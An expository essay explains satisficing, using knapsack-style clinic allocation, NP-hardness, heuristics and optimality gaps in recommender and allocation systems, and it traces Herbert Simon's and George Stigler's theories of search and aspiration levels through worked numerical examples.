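# Satisficing and Approximate Solutions in Recommendation and Allocation Systems

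## Hard decision problems and the systems that face them

Satisficing means searching until an option meets a set standard and taking it, without checking whether a better one exists. Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist who introduced the word to the study of decisions, used it to describe people and firms with limited knowledge and time. Software engineers face a related problem when they write programs that choose from a very large set of possibilities. A best choice exists, but finding it may take too long, so the program returns one that comes close. Such programs now pick the products and videos that people see online, and they help decide who gets a place on a programme with more applicants than places. Defenders of close-to-best answers often borrow Simon's idea. Their argument uses a few terms from optimisation, the mathematics of finding best choices, which a small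 example can introduce.

### A clinic with ten hours

A clinic has 10 hours of staff time and four applicants. Each applicant needs a fixed number of hours and would gain a certain amount of health benefit from the full treatment. Partial treatment brings no benefit.

| Applicant | Hours needed | Benefit | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 39 | 9.75 |
| C | 5 | 50 | 10 |
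| D | 5 | 48 | 9.6 |

The objective is the quantity that a decision procedure tries to maximise or minimise, here the total benefit. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable choice must meet. The clinic's only constraint is that the hours must total no more than 10. A feasible solution is any choice that meets every constraint, even if it scores poorly on the objective. Treating B alone is feasible, and so is treating nobody. An optimum is a feasible solution that no other feasible solution beats on the objective, and optimising means choosing one.

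Four applicants make 16 possible groups, counting the empty one. Seven of those need more than 10 hours. Of the nine that fit, the optimum is A and B, who use all the hours and total 99. C and D also use all the hours and total 98. B and C total 89, and B and D total 87. The other five are the four single applicants and the empty group.

Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker who wants to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load. It occurs within many larger problems. Da Silva, de Queiroz and Schouery (2026) point out in *Solving Hard Instances from Knapsack and Bounded Knapsack Problems* that programs that route delivery vehicles or pack goods into bins solve knapsack problems as intermediate steps.

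### Why the best choice can be hard to find

With four applicants, the possible groups are few enough to list by hand, but each additional applicant doubles their number, because every existing group can either include the new applicant or not. Ten applicants make 1,024 groups, 20 make about a million, and 60 make more than a billion billion. A computer that checks a billion groups a second would need 36 years to check every group for 60 applicants and about 40 trillion years for 100. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2019), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design*, describe the same doubling in auctions where each bidder wants one particular bundle of items and the seller looks for the most valuable set of bidders whose bundles do not overlap. They say checking every set becomes infeasible at around 50 bidders.

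The count grows even faster when order also matters. *Elements of Scheduling* (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020), a collection of chapters on assigning jobs to machines, gives (n + m − 1)!/(m − 1)! as the number of ways to divide n jobs among m machines and order the jobs on each. Ten jobs on two machines allow 39,916,800 schedules.

A huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. There are far more ways to order 100 names than to choose a group from 100 applicants, yet any computer can sort the names at once because it can find the right order without trying all the others. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) gives sorting and finding the shortest path through a network as examples of problems in P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. This is what "fast" usually means in this field, and it means that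 the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube.

A second class, NP, contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, whether or not it can find them quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate the difference with a Sudoku, which may take an hour to fill in and seconds to verify. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every possible one.

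A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast exact method for it would give fast methods for all of them. The knapsack problem is NP-hard, so no fast method finds the optimum on every input unless P equals NP. That question was still open in early December 2026, and Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. Nobody knows a fast general method for checking that a solution is optimal, either. Two additions are enough to check that C and D fit into 10 hours and total at least 98, but not that no other group does better.

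NP-hardness concerns the worst inputs, though, and many real inputs are easy. When the hours are whole numbers, a program can solve the clinic's problem by filling in a table with a row for each applicant and a column for each number of available hours. Each cell records the best total possible with that many hours and the applicants up to that row, which the program works out from the row above with a single comparison. For 100 applicants and 1,000 hours, the table has about 100,000 cells and takes a fraction of a second to fill, so a real clinic with only this constraint would not need to approximate. The problem gets harder when the capacity is an enormous number or when several resources are scarce at once, because each resource multiplies the number of columns. Five resources with 1,000 units each require a million billion columns.

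Da Silva and colleagues note that COMBO, a knapsack program from 1999, runs in close to linear time on most test problems, so doubling the items roughly doubles the time. Another team published 3,240 deliberately hard problems in 2022, each with only 400 to 1,200 items, and 263 of them remained unsolved after two hours. All 263 had a capacity of 10 billion. The team designed the problems to have a very large number of nearly equivalent solutions, with slightly different profits and weights, and a program that must find the best one has to keep track of a great many of them. Da Silva and colleagues' own program, RECORD, which is also exact, is several times faster on hard cases like these. Fortnow writes on the Computational Complexity blog that P could differ from NP even if existing solvers work well on the problems people care about.

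### Exact algorithms, heuristics and approximation algorithms

If P and NP differ, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem can find optimal solutions quickly for every input. *The Whats and Whys of Approximation Algorithms*, the opening of a textbook, treats the field as a choice of which of these three requirements to relax.

An exact algorithm always returns an optimum but is not guaranteed to be fast. The standard exact method for problems with yes-or-no choices is branch and bound, which splits the possibilities into branches and discards any branch that provably cannot contain a better solution than the best found so far. Suppose a program has already found the group A and B, with a total of 99, and now divides all groups into those with A and those without. For the groups without A, it computes an upper bound by allowing fractions of a treatment. Five hours for C, four for B, and the last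 hour for a fifth of D give 50 + 39 + 9.6 = 98.6. No group without A can exceed 98.6, so the program discards all eight without checking them individually. Of the groups with A, only A alone and A with B fit in the available time, which proves that 99 is the best total.

A heuristic is a procedure that often gives good solutions but has no proven guarantee. The obvious heuristic for the clinic is a greedy rule that takes applicants in order of benefit per hour and skips anyone who no longer fits. A and C tie at 10. If the clinic takes A first, A uses 6 hours, C no longer fits, and B fills the remaining 4, for a total benefit of 99. If the clinic takes C first, C uses 5 hours, A no longer fits, and B uses 4 of the remaining 5, leaving one hour unused and a total benefit of 89.

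The greedy rule can do far worse than that. Suppose a clinic has the same 10 hours and two applicants, one who needs 1 hour and gains 11, and one who needs all 10 hours and gains 100. The rule accepts the first applicant, who gains more per hour, and this leaves too little time for the second. The total gain is 11 out of a possible 100.

An approximation algorithm is a fast algorithm with a proof that its result is within a stated factor of the optimum on every input. Sanjeev Arora's opening lecture in *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) defines this formally. An algorithm has approximation ratio α if the value of its output is always at least α times the optimum for maximisation problems, or at most α times the optimum for minimisation problems. Arora then asks how an algorithm can be guaranteed to come close to an optimum that is itself too hard to compute. One common way is to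 compare the output with an overestimate of the optimum that is easy to compute.

A small change to the greedy rule guarantees at least half the optimal benefit, provided that each applicant alone would fit. The changed rule compares the greedy total with the benefit of treating only the first applicant who did not fit, and chooses the larger. That applicant and those accepted before them have the best rates on the list and would together need more than the available hours, so their combined benefit is at least the optimum. Either the applicant who did not fit or the group accepted before them must therefore provide at least half the optimum. In the two-applicant case the changed rule gets 100. With the four applicants and the tie broken towards C, it still gets 89, far above the guaranteed 49.5. Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen remark that a method with a worst-case guarantee of 50% might well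 reach 90% or more on typical inputs.

### The optimality gap

The optimality gap is the difference between a solution's score and the best possible score, usually given as a percentage of the best. The gap is 1/99, about 1%, for C and D, and 10/99, about 10%, for B and C. A near-optimal solution is a feasible one whose gap is below a chosen tolerance, so at a tolerance of 2%, C and D is near-optimal but B and C is not.

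The best possible score is unknown during a run, so a solver (a general program for such problems) estimates the gap by comparing the best solution found so far with its current upper bound on that score. If the clinic could treat fractions of people, it could reach 100 by treating A fully and giving C four of the five hours. A solver that has found A and B but has only this bound of 100 reports a gap of 1/99, about 1%, although the true gap is zero. If it has found C and D, it reports 2/98, about 2%, although the true gap is about 1%. The reported gap is never smaller than the true gap but can be much larger. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap*, a support page from the maker of a commercial solver, describes runs in which the program has already found the optimum while the reported gap is still 40%. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*,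 show a run on a power-grid line-switching problem in which the solver found the optimal solution after about 57 seconds but took nearly 120 to finish because it still had to prove that the solution was optimal.

Solvers therefore stop when they reach a set tolerance. The default for Gurobi's *MIPGap* setting is 0.01%. The operator, the body that runs the system and sets its objective, tolerance and time limit, can change this. With a tolerance of 3%, a solver that found C and D first could stop and report success.

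### What recommendation and allocation systems decide

A recommendation system chooses a few items from a catalogue of millions or billions to show one person at a given moment. The objective is usually commercial. According to *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (2025), which reviews industry papers from 2020 to 2024, companies judge these systems by gains in revenue, user engagement or efficiency.

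Large recommendation and search systems have very little time to choose among millions or billions of items. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes a catalogue of billions of products, where a sixth of the product records change every day and each search request must get its candidate products within tens of milliseconds. The tests in *GRank* (2025), at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, cover 42 million items and hold 99% of requests to 100 milliseconds or less. No system can study every item closely at that speed, so operators work in stages. The first stage, retrieval, uses a fast method to cut the catalogue to a small set of candidates. *Retrieval-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that methods that look items up in a prepared index take less than 5 milliseconds. A slower and more careful model then ranks the candidates. According to *MUSE* (2025), the shopping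 site Taobao goes from billions of items to about a thousand before ranking begins.

There are roughly 5 × 10^69 ways to choose ten items from 42 million, but whether that number matters depends on the objective. If the score of a selection is the sum of separate scores for its items, the best selection is the ten highest-scoring items, and the only difficulty is finding them in time. If items affect one another, for example because the operator does not want ten near-identical videos, the system has to choose among combinations, and many versions of that problem are NP-hard.

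An allocation system decides who gets a limited good, such as a clinic's hours, a school place, or a visit from a housing adviser. It often has hours or days to do this and far fewer candidates than a recommendation system, so the difficulty comes more from the number of possible combinations than from the time limit. The clinic's table gives the benefits, but a real system usually has to predict them, and the allocation with the highest predicted benefit may not have the highest actual benefit. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) surveys work that credits prediction with better targeting of scarce resources, as well as work suggesting that much of the course of a life may be unpredictable by any method.

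Many allocation systems do not search through combinations of candidates. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), on programmes that send canvassers to prevent evictions, describes the common arrangement, in which a programme ranks candidates by score and works down the list until the budget runs out. If everyone costs the same to help, this method is exact, because the top-scoring candidates the budget can cover also have the highest total score. When costs differ, as they do at the clinic, working down the list is the greedy rule again.

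## What Simon meant by satisficing

Simon came to the idea by watching public officials make decisions. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978), describes his study of Milwaukee's playgrounds in 1934 and 1935. The school board and the city's public works department ran the playgrounds jointly. The heads of the two organizations seemed to agree about the programme's aims, yet they argued constantly about how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising the children. According to Simon's economics textbooks, they should have shifted money until the last dollar spent on each activity brought the same return, but nobody had a way to measure those returns. One official saw a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, while the other saw it as a place where children could play together with adult help.

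### From the 1947 book to the word itself

Simon's book *Administrative Behavior* (1947) grew out of his doctoral thesis at the University of Chicago. In it, Simon lists three ways in which real decisions fall short of perfect rationality. People know only some of the consequences of each choice, they can only partly foresee how much they will value those consequences, and they think of only a few of the possible actions. *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)* (Brown, 2004) credits this book with the first statement of satisficing. Other readers have interpreted the book's decision-maker as a maximiser, with some justification, because Simon also tells administrators to choose the alternative that produces the largest result from given resources.

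Simon first used the word "satisfice" in his 1956 paper *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, where he wrote that organisms "adapt well enough to 'satisfice'" but do not in general optimise. The word is not in the first edition of *Administrative Behavior* or in his 1955 paper, which sets out the procedure in detail. He added it to the book's second edition in 1957, with the gloss "good enough". According to Giarlotta and Petralia's *Simon's bounded rationality* (2024), his broader term for choice under limited knowledge and computing power, "bounded rationality", also dates from 1957.

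Simon's 1955 paper deals with the chooser, and his 1956 paper with the environment in which the choice is made. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory. The 1956 paper models an organism searching for scarce resources. In *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of that model, fairly direct movement and good vision both matter to the success of the search.

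A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the surroundings matter. Suppose that an animal follows the rule "walk until you see food", that one place in 10,000 has food, and that the animal can make 100 moves before it starves. If each move brings 1,000 new places into view, the animal will fail to see food in time only about once in 22,000 journeys. If each move brings just 10 new places into view, the same rule will fail about nine times in ten.

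Economists were slow to take up the idea. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, found only 35 citations of the 1955 paper up to 1969. By the time of his Nobel lecture, Simon could describe a developed theory of bounded rationality with two central concepts, search and satisficing. A chooser who does not have all the options at the start must search for them and needs a way to decide when to stop.

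### The model of 1955

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon starts from the "economic man" of standard theory, who knows the options, has a stable ranking of the results and can calculate which option leads to the best result. He wanted to replace economic man with a decision-maker who has only the information and computing power that people and other organisms actually have.

The model has a set A of possible actions, and within it a smaller set Å of actions that the chooser considers. Each action a may lead to one or more outcomes, which make up the set Sₐ. A payoff function V assigns a value V(s) to each outcome s.

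Standard theory offers several rules for choosing an action. A cautious chooser takes the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A chooser who knows the probabilities takes the action with the highest average payoff. If each action has only one possible outcome, the chooser takes the action with the largest payoff. All of these rules depend on a complete ranking of outcomes. Simon argued that there was no evidence that people make, or could make, such calculations in choices of any complexity.

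His main simplification is to let V take only two values, 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. (For games he also allows three, for a win, a draw and a loss.) The aspiration level is the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The chooser then proceeds as follows:

1. Find a set S′ of outcomes that are all satisfactory.
2. Look among the considered actions for one whose possible outcomes all lie in S′.
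3. When examining actions one at a time, take the first that passes.

A traveller has to reach a meeting by nine o'clock, so any arrival time up to nine is satisfactory. The 8:10 train fails the test because it may arrive at any time between 8:45 and 9:15. The 7:40 train arrives between 8:20 and 8:50, so it passes, and the traveller books it without looking into the coach or the other railway line.

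The test in step 2 is strict, since a single possible bad outcome rules an action out. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), a draft for the RAND Corporation with the same title as the published paper, also gives looser versions. One requires the average payoff to reach a set level, and another requires the probability of a payoff below that level to be small. Simon left both out of the published paper.

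The procedure saves effort because the chooser can be selective about what to find out. At the start, the traveller has a rough idea of when each train might arrive. After deciding which arrival times are acceptable, the traveller needs to look up only the trains that might meet them. Simon adds that once this search succeeds, more information cannot improve the choice. This is true only if the payoff has just two values. If the traveller would also like a cheap ticket, more information could help.

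Step 3 means that when several options are satisfactory, the order of the search determines which one the chooser takes. This matters a good deal for allocation. Suppose the clinic from the previous section regards any total benefit of 95 or more as satisfactory. A and B together give 99, and C and D together give 98, so both pairs pass. If the clinic examines C and D first, it treats them, and A and B get nothing. Simon noticed this problem in chess, where he had no theory to predict which good move a player would examine first.

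### Selling a house

Simon's main illustration is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. He himself raises the objection that any sensible seller would prefer an offer of $25,000 to one of $16,000, although both are satisfactory.

One of his replies is that the seller may never face that choice, because offers often come one after another and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. His other reply is that the two-valued payoff may approximate a finer one closely enough, if extra money above a certain point adds little to the seller's satisfaction. Neither reply covers a seller who has both offers in hand and would value the extra $9,000. But in Simon's model, a seller who receives several offers on the same day takes the highest, so his version of satisficing gives no reason to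 pass over a better option already in view. Artinger and colleagues report that Simon later thought "best so far" summarized the idea better than "good enough".

In the appendix, Simon works out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows how likely each offer is on each future day. Today's acceptance price should equal the average amount the seller would get by refusing today and acting optimally afterwards. The seller can calculate this by working backwards from the last day.

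In a small example of that calculation, with invented figures, the seller has three days and receives one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the third day the seller must accept that day's offer.

| Day | Average price if the house is still unsold that morning | Best acceptance price that day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $15,000 | none, takes any offer |
| 2 | $16,000 | $15,000 |
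| 1 | $16,667 | $16,000 |

A seller who refuses an offer on the second day will get $15,000 on average, so the seller should refuse $12,000 and accept $18,000, and could do either with $15,000. The expected sale price at the start of the second day is therefore (15,000 + 15,000 + 18,000)/3 = $16,000, so on the first day the seller should accept only $18,000. A seller who instead accepts any offer of at least $15,000, and any offer at all on the last day, would average $16,333, about 2% less than with the best strategy.

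The trouble is the information that the better rule requires. Simon points out that the seller needs virtually complete knowledge of the distribution of offers for all the later days, whereas a seller with a fixed acceptance price needs only to compare each offer with it. He thought that real sellers do something cruder. They assume some price at which they could certainly sell in the end, start with a high acceptance price, watch what comes in, and adjust without ever calculating a probability. In the Nobel lecture Simon recalls this model as an anticipation of the economist George Stigler's influential 1961 theory, in which a buyer searches until the cost of searching further equals the expected return. (He places it in his 1956 paper, but it is in the appendix of the 1955 one.)

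### How aspiration levels move

The term "aspiration level" comes from psychology. Artinger and colleagues trace it to Tamara Dembo's work in German in 1931 and Kurt Lewin's in English in 1935. Simon adopted the psychologists' finding that these levels change with experience. A person's level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. He called this "a vague principle" and noted that it could be formally defined in several ways.

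Without this adjustment, the chooser might find many satisfactory options, or none. A rising standard reduces the number towards one, and a falling standard eventually makes some option acceptable. For example, a seller who begins at $20,000 and hears no offer above $14,500 for a month will probably come to see $14,500 as a fair price. An option can therefore become satisfactory without getting any better, so a person's satisfaction with a result may reflect what they are used to more than the quality of the result.

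A chooser who finds no satisfactory option can lower the standard or widen the set Å, as a seller does by advertising in another town. In Simon's account, a more persistent chooser relies more on widening the search than on changing the standard. He had some informal evidence that people do widen the search. He gave students and friends a problem in which one of the permitted choices promised either a very large profit or ruin, with no way to work out the odds. They were extremely reluctant to keep to the permitted choices and tried to invent safer ones.

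Artinger and Gigerenzer later analysed the pricing of 628 used-car dealers and found that 97% relied on some form of satisficing. Most set the first price in the middle of the range for comparable cars and cut it by about 3% if the car had not sold after about 24 days. About a fifth, mostly smaller dealerships, started low and never changed the price. Dealers who cut their prices waited less time to do so where they had more competitors nearby. These findings are close to what Simon guessed about house sellers, but they don't show how much money the rule made or lost the dealers.

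### Chess moves and production plans

Simon used chess as an example. A player in the middle of a game cannot follow every line of play to the end, but can recognise some positions as clearly won. So the player picks a move that seems to lead to such a position, considers the opponent's possible replies, and drops the move if any reply would prevent that position. Simon tried this on two middle-game positions, looking ahead sixteen moves, eight by each side. He estimated that there were about 10^24 legal variations, which implies roughly 32 possible moves at each turn. With this method he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations.

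This was a rough estimate from two positions that Simon analysed himself, but later research points the same way. *From substantive to procedural rationality*, an essay Simon wrote in the 1970s, draws on work by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot and others on expert players, who seldom consider as many as 100 branches before they move. Simon acknowledged that the saving depends on chess players being able to recognise enough of the won positions for the method to find one.

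Chess also suits satisficing better than most problems do. A player who finds a forced checkmate normally plays it without looking for another, and loses nothing by doing so, because every win counts the same. The two-valued payoff is therefore correct for chess but only an approximation for the house and the clinic, where stopping early can mean missing a better option.

Simon found a similar shortcut in linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. His example is a national mobilisation plan that must not require more workers or steel-making capacity than the economy has. Checking that a plan stays within those limits is a feasibility test, and finding the best such plan is optimisation. Simon remarked that a planner who asks only for a payoff above a given amount can write this requirement as one more inequality, alongside the limits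 on labour and steel. The whole problem then becomes a feasibility test, and the planner need not look for a better plan once one passes.

He thought this might be enough for all practical purposes, "provided the minimum required pay-off can be set 'reasonably'". In the clinic example, much depends on that condition. The clinic treats whole people, so its problem is not a linear program, but it can add a minimum total in the same way. With a minimum of 80, four groups pass, with totals of 87, 89, 98 and 99. At 95, only the best two pass. At 100, no group does, and the clinic has to lower its standard or find more staff time.

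An aspiration level of this kind differs from a solver's tolerance, which is a distance from the optimum. The clinic can set a minimum of 95 without knowing the optimum. A solution can meet an aspiration level and still be far from optimal, as the group with a total of 87 is when the minimum is 80. A solution can also be optimal but unsatisfactory. If the clinic's funder insists on a total of 100, even the optimal group, A and B, falls short.

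### A separate standard for each component

So far each outcome has had a single payoff. Simon thought that this often asked too much, because it assumes that the chooser can put everything that matters on one scale. He therefore let the payoff be a vector, a list of separate values V₁, V₂, and so on up to Vₙ, each with its own minimum k₁, k₂, up to kₙ. The payoff is satisfactory only if

Vᵢ(s) ≥ kᵢ for all i.

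The chooser then looks, as before, for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory in this sense. A surplus on one component cannot make up for a shortfall on another. Simon gives the components three possible meanings:

- They can be different things that one person values. Someone comparing jobs may care about salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige, with no rate of exchange between them.
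- They can be the payoffs of one action under different possible outcomes. If all the minimums are equal, the rule gives the chooser a guaranteed minimum whatever happens.
- They can be the payoffs of different people, when a group makes a decision together and its members want different things.

When the components are payoffs to different people, the rule can reject one option and accept another with a lower total. Suppose one option gives three people payoffs of 9, 9 and 1, and another gives them 6, 5 and 5. The first has the higher total, 19 against 16, but if everyone's minimum is 4, only the second is satisfactory. A minimum on the total would not have this effect, because the first option meets any such minimum that the second meets.

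Simon connects the group case to his earlier work on organisations and does not present it as a theory of fairness, although a reader could use it as one. In the theory he describes in his Nobel lecture, an organisation survives only if its employees, investors, customers and suppliers are all willing to stay in it. On this reading, a person's minimum is whatever keeps them from leaving, which may be less than they deserve, especially if they have nowhere else to go. The theory also does not predict how the participants will share any surplus once they all have enough to stay.

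The rule also inherits the problem that a solution may not exist. At the clinic, the four full treatments would take 20 hours, but only 10 are available. If every applicant must get some benefit, no group passes. Lowering the minimums helps only if one of them falls to zero, which means accepting that somebody gets nothing.

### Describing choice and recommending it

Simon offered satisficing both as a description of how people choose and as a reasonable way to choose. Evidence that people satisfice does not by itself show that satisficing is reasonable.

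In 1955 Simon had little descriptive evidence, as he acknowledged. He drew on common experience and what he called "casual empiricism", and he did not suggest that people simplify in all these ways all the time. By 1978 he had much more evidence, including laboratory work on puzzles and chess and many case studies of firms. He also cited Howard Kunreuther's studies of flood insurance, which found that people's decisions departed widely from maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes to them, weighted by probability. He conceded that the case studies, though almost all consistent with his theory, could not yet be used to test it formally. Much of this evidence counts against maximising but does not show that people follow the specific procedure he described in 1955.

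An experiment that Simon describes in the 1970s essay shows why a description of how people choose is not automatically a recommendation. Subjects had to predict the next symbol in a random sequence in which 70% of the symbols were of one kind. The best strategy is to predict the common symbol every time, which is right 70% of the time. Almost nobody did this, and the only exceptions Simon knew of were expert game theorists at the RAND Corporation. Most people looked for patterns and guessed each symbol about as often as it occurred, which is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), even though the better strategy is easy to carry out.

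Simon recommends satisficing because of the chooser's limits. In his 1955 paper he argues that a person generally does not know what further search would cost and has no set of weights for comparing different kinds of payoff. He wrote that how to act rationally within those limits is a separate question from how to increase the person's abilities. A chooser who lacks the knowledge needed to optimise is therefore not irrational for failing to do so.

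The argument therefore depends on the limits being real. Artinger and colleagues sort decisions by what the chooser can know and compute. If the chooser knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, and can do the calculation, optimisation sets the standard and satisficing usually does worse. If some outcomes are unforeseeable, or the problem is intractable, satisficing can do better than more complex methods. Many allocation problems are intractable in theory, but a clinic whose only constraint is its hours can find its optimum easily, so Simon's argument does not justify stopping early there. When a computer does the choosing, the relevant limits are those of the program and its data, and evidence about how people choose has little bearing on them.

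### Substantive and procedural rationality

In the same essay Simon named two standards for decisions. Behaviour is substantively rational when it is suited to achieving given goals under given conditions and constraints, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. One can judge substantive rationality from the choice and the situation, but judging procedural rationality requires knowing how the chooser arrived at the choice.

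His example of substantive rationality is finding the cheapest diet that supplies enough protein, vitamins and minerals. Once the prices, the nutrients in each food and the nutritional requirements are fixed, he says, only one answer is substantively rational. That answer does not depend on who is choosing or how they think, which is why economists who assumed substantive rationality felt no need for psychology.

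The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, shows the limits of that standard. A computer could in principle find the shortest trip by listing every route, but Simon saw no point in prescribing the best route if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computing. A useful theory for such problems recommends efficient procedures for finding good routes. He described the mathematics of computation as a normative theory of procedural rationality, so in his view someone who designs a heuristic is working out how one ought to decide.

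The two standards can lead to different judgements. A clinic that draws names from a hat may happen to treat A and B, which is the best possible choice. If it instead runs a sound program for a sensible length of time and treats C and D, the total benefit is one unit lower, but Simon's standard favours this approach because the method is better. A and B, who would have been treated under the optimum, may still want to know why the program stopped when it did.

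Simon's definition leaves open what counts as appropriate deliberation. His fullest example is a rule that he and three colleagues designed for setting a factory's level of production. They represented the costs by a quadratic function so that a computer could easily find the optimum, and they expected the answer to be a good decision in the real factory, though not the best one. Simon counted simplifying the problem in this way as a form of satisficing, along with stopping at a satisfactory answer to a more realistic problem. He considered a decision acceptable if it was better than the one the firm would make without the formal method. This is a modest test because it doesn't compare the decision with the best one possible. He also made the stricter demand that anyone using the approximation justify it separately for each application.

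## Is satisficing only optimising with the cost of search counted?

Searching takes time and money, so someone who stops at a good enough option may have judged that looking further would cost more than it would gain. In that case, satisficing is ordinary optimisation with the cost of search included in the objective. If all satisficing works this way, the term adds nothing, and stopping early can be justified only by comparing the cost of continuing with the likely gain. Any satisficing that does not work this way needs a different justification.

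### The price at which to stop looking

Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, gave this reading its standard form. A buyer searches the optimum amount when one more visit to a seller costs as much as it saves on average. In Stigler's example, half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. A buyer who visits one seller pays $2.50 on average. A buyer who visits two pays $3 only if both ask it, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average falls to $2.25. The table adds an invented cost of 10 cents a visit.

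| Sellers visited | Average lowest price | Saving from the last visit | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.50 | | $2.60 |
| 2 | $2.25 | 25 cents | $2.45 |
| 3 | $2.125 | 12.5 cents | $2.425 |
| 4 | $2.0625 | 6.25 cents | $2.4625 |

It is worth visiting a third seller but not a fourth. A buyer who wants ten units saves ten times as much at each visit, so should visit six sellers.

This buyer fixes the number of visits in advance, and so visits two more shops even if the first one quotes $2. It is cheaper to decide after each quote whether to continue. A buyer holding a $3 quote has an even chance of saving a dollar at the next shop, so the visit is worth 50 cents on average and costs 10. A buyer holding a $2 quote can't save any more. The best rule is therefore to continue until a shop quotes $2, which takes two visits on average and brings the average total to $2.20.

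That is a satisficing rule, with a price of $2 as the standard. The best rule has this form whenever a searcher knows the distribution F of the options' values, pays the same cost c to examine each one and can go back to an earlier option. The best standard r is then the solution of

∫ (z − r) dF(z) = c,

where the integral runs over all values z above r. The left side is the average amount by which the next option would beat r, counting zero when it falls short. The number of options still unexamined does not appear in the equation, because the searcher only ever has to compare what is in hand with the price of one more look.

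Simon's optimal acceptance price for the house seller works in much the same way. Simon and Stigler agree about what an ideal searcher would do but disagree about whether a real searcher could work out r.

### What the searcher would have to know

Simon said in his Nobel lecture that Stigler had poured the theory of search "back into the old bottle of classical utility maximization". To set the cost of search equal to its return, a buyer has to estimate both, in a situation already too complex to optimise. Theories of this kind therefore add to the buyer's calculations, because the buyer has to work out both what the prices are and what it would be worth to know them more accurately.

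Stigler conceded that a buyer who enters a wholly new market has no idea how widely prices vary, and so no idea how much search is rational. He supposed that such a buyer would estimate the spread while searching, and left that problem to others. *Evaluating Search Cost Models* (Düll, Karle and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classic search models that followed assume consumers know the true price distribution.

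A small change to Stigler's example shows what happens without that knowledge. Suppose the buyer thinks it equally likely that half the sellers ask $2 and the rest $3, or that everyone asks $3. After one $3 quote, the chance that cheaper sellers exist drops to a third, so the next visit is worth about 17 cents. After two, the chance drops to a fifth, and the next visit is worth 10 cents and no longer worth making. A second buyer, who starts out 90% sure that there are cheaper sellers, will keep going until six sellers have asked $3. Both buyers search optimally given their starting beliefs, but they have no way to choose those beliefs by optimising.

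Better information does not always make the best action easy to find. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) studies a chooser who knows exactly how a piece of evidence is produced but still has to work out what it implies. An investor, for example, may know how a firm's accounts and audits lead to its published report. Unless one action is best whatever the truth is, no fast method can find the best action for every such process, under a standard complexity assumption similar to P ≠ NP. Settling for an approximate answer does not help much. Suppose the investor gets 10 from buying a good company, 2 from buying a bad one, and 5 from keeping the money. Always keeping the money, without reading the report, secures at least half of the best possible payoff. If P ≠ NP, no fast deterministic method can guarantee more than half after every possible report. These are worst-case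 results, and many real reports are easy to interpret.

Simon conceded that if a chooser's aspiration level keeps adapting to experience, it might in the long run settle at the point that is optimal once the cost of search is included. This is most plausible for someone who faces the same kind of choice repeatedly, such as a used-car dealer.

### An experiment with sums

It is hard to tell from people's choices whether their standards match the optimal ones, because almost any choice fits the satisficing model if the chooser could have looked at the options in any order. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, designed a laboratory task that records the search as it happens.

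Students at New York University saw lists of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each option was an amount of money written in words as a chain of three or seven additions and subtractions, so the students had to do the sum to learn its value. The values followed a distribution with an average of about $4 and a maximum of $35. The instructions included a graph of this distribution, so the students had the knowledge that Stigler's buyer needs.

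In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They missed the best option in 38% of rounds and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17% of the maximum. When there were 40 options with seven operations each, they missed it in 65% of rounds and gave up an average of $7.12.

In the second experiment, 76 students could change their selection at any time within two minutes, and their payment depended on the option selected at a random moment revealed only afterwards. They therefore had a reason to keep the best option found so far selected, which let the researchers follow each step of the search. Sixty-eight of the students moved from lower to higher values much more consistently than random switching would produce. Caplin and colleagues then estimated a threshold for each type of list. If students satisfice, they should keep searching when their selected option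 is worth less than the threshold and stop when it is worth more. This rule matched about 86% of decisions with short sums and 78% with long ones, compared with the 50% expected from arbitrary stopping.

Two other explanations fitted worse. Students who found a high value straight away stopped early, so they were not searching for a fixed time. They also did not seem to be examining every option and getting the sums wrong, because errors large enough to explain their losses would have made them switch to worse options far more often than they did.

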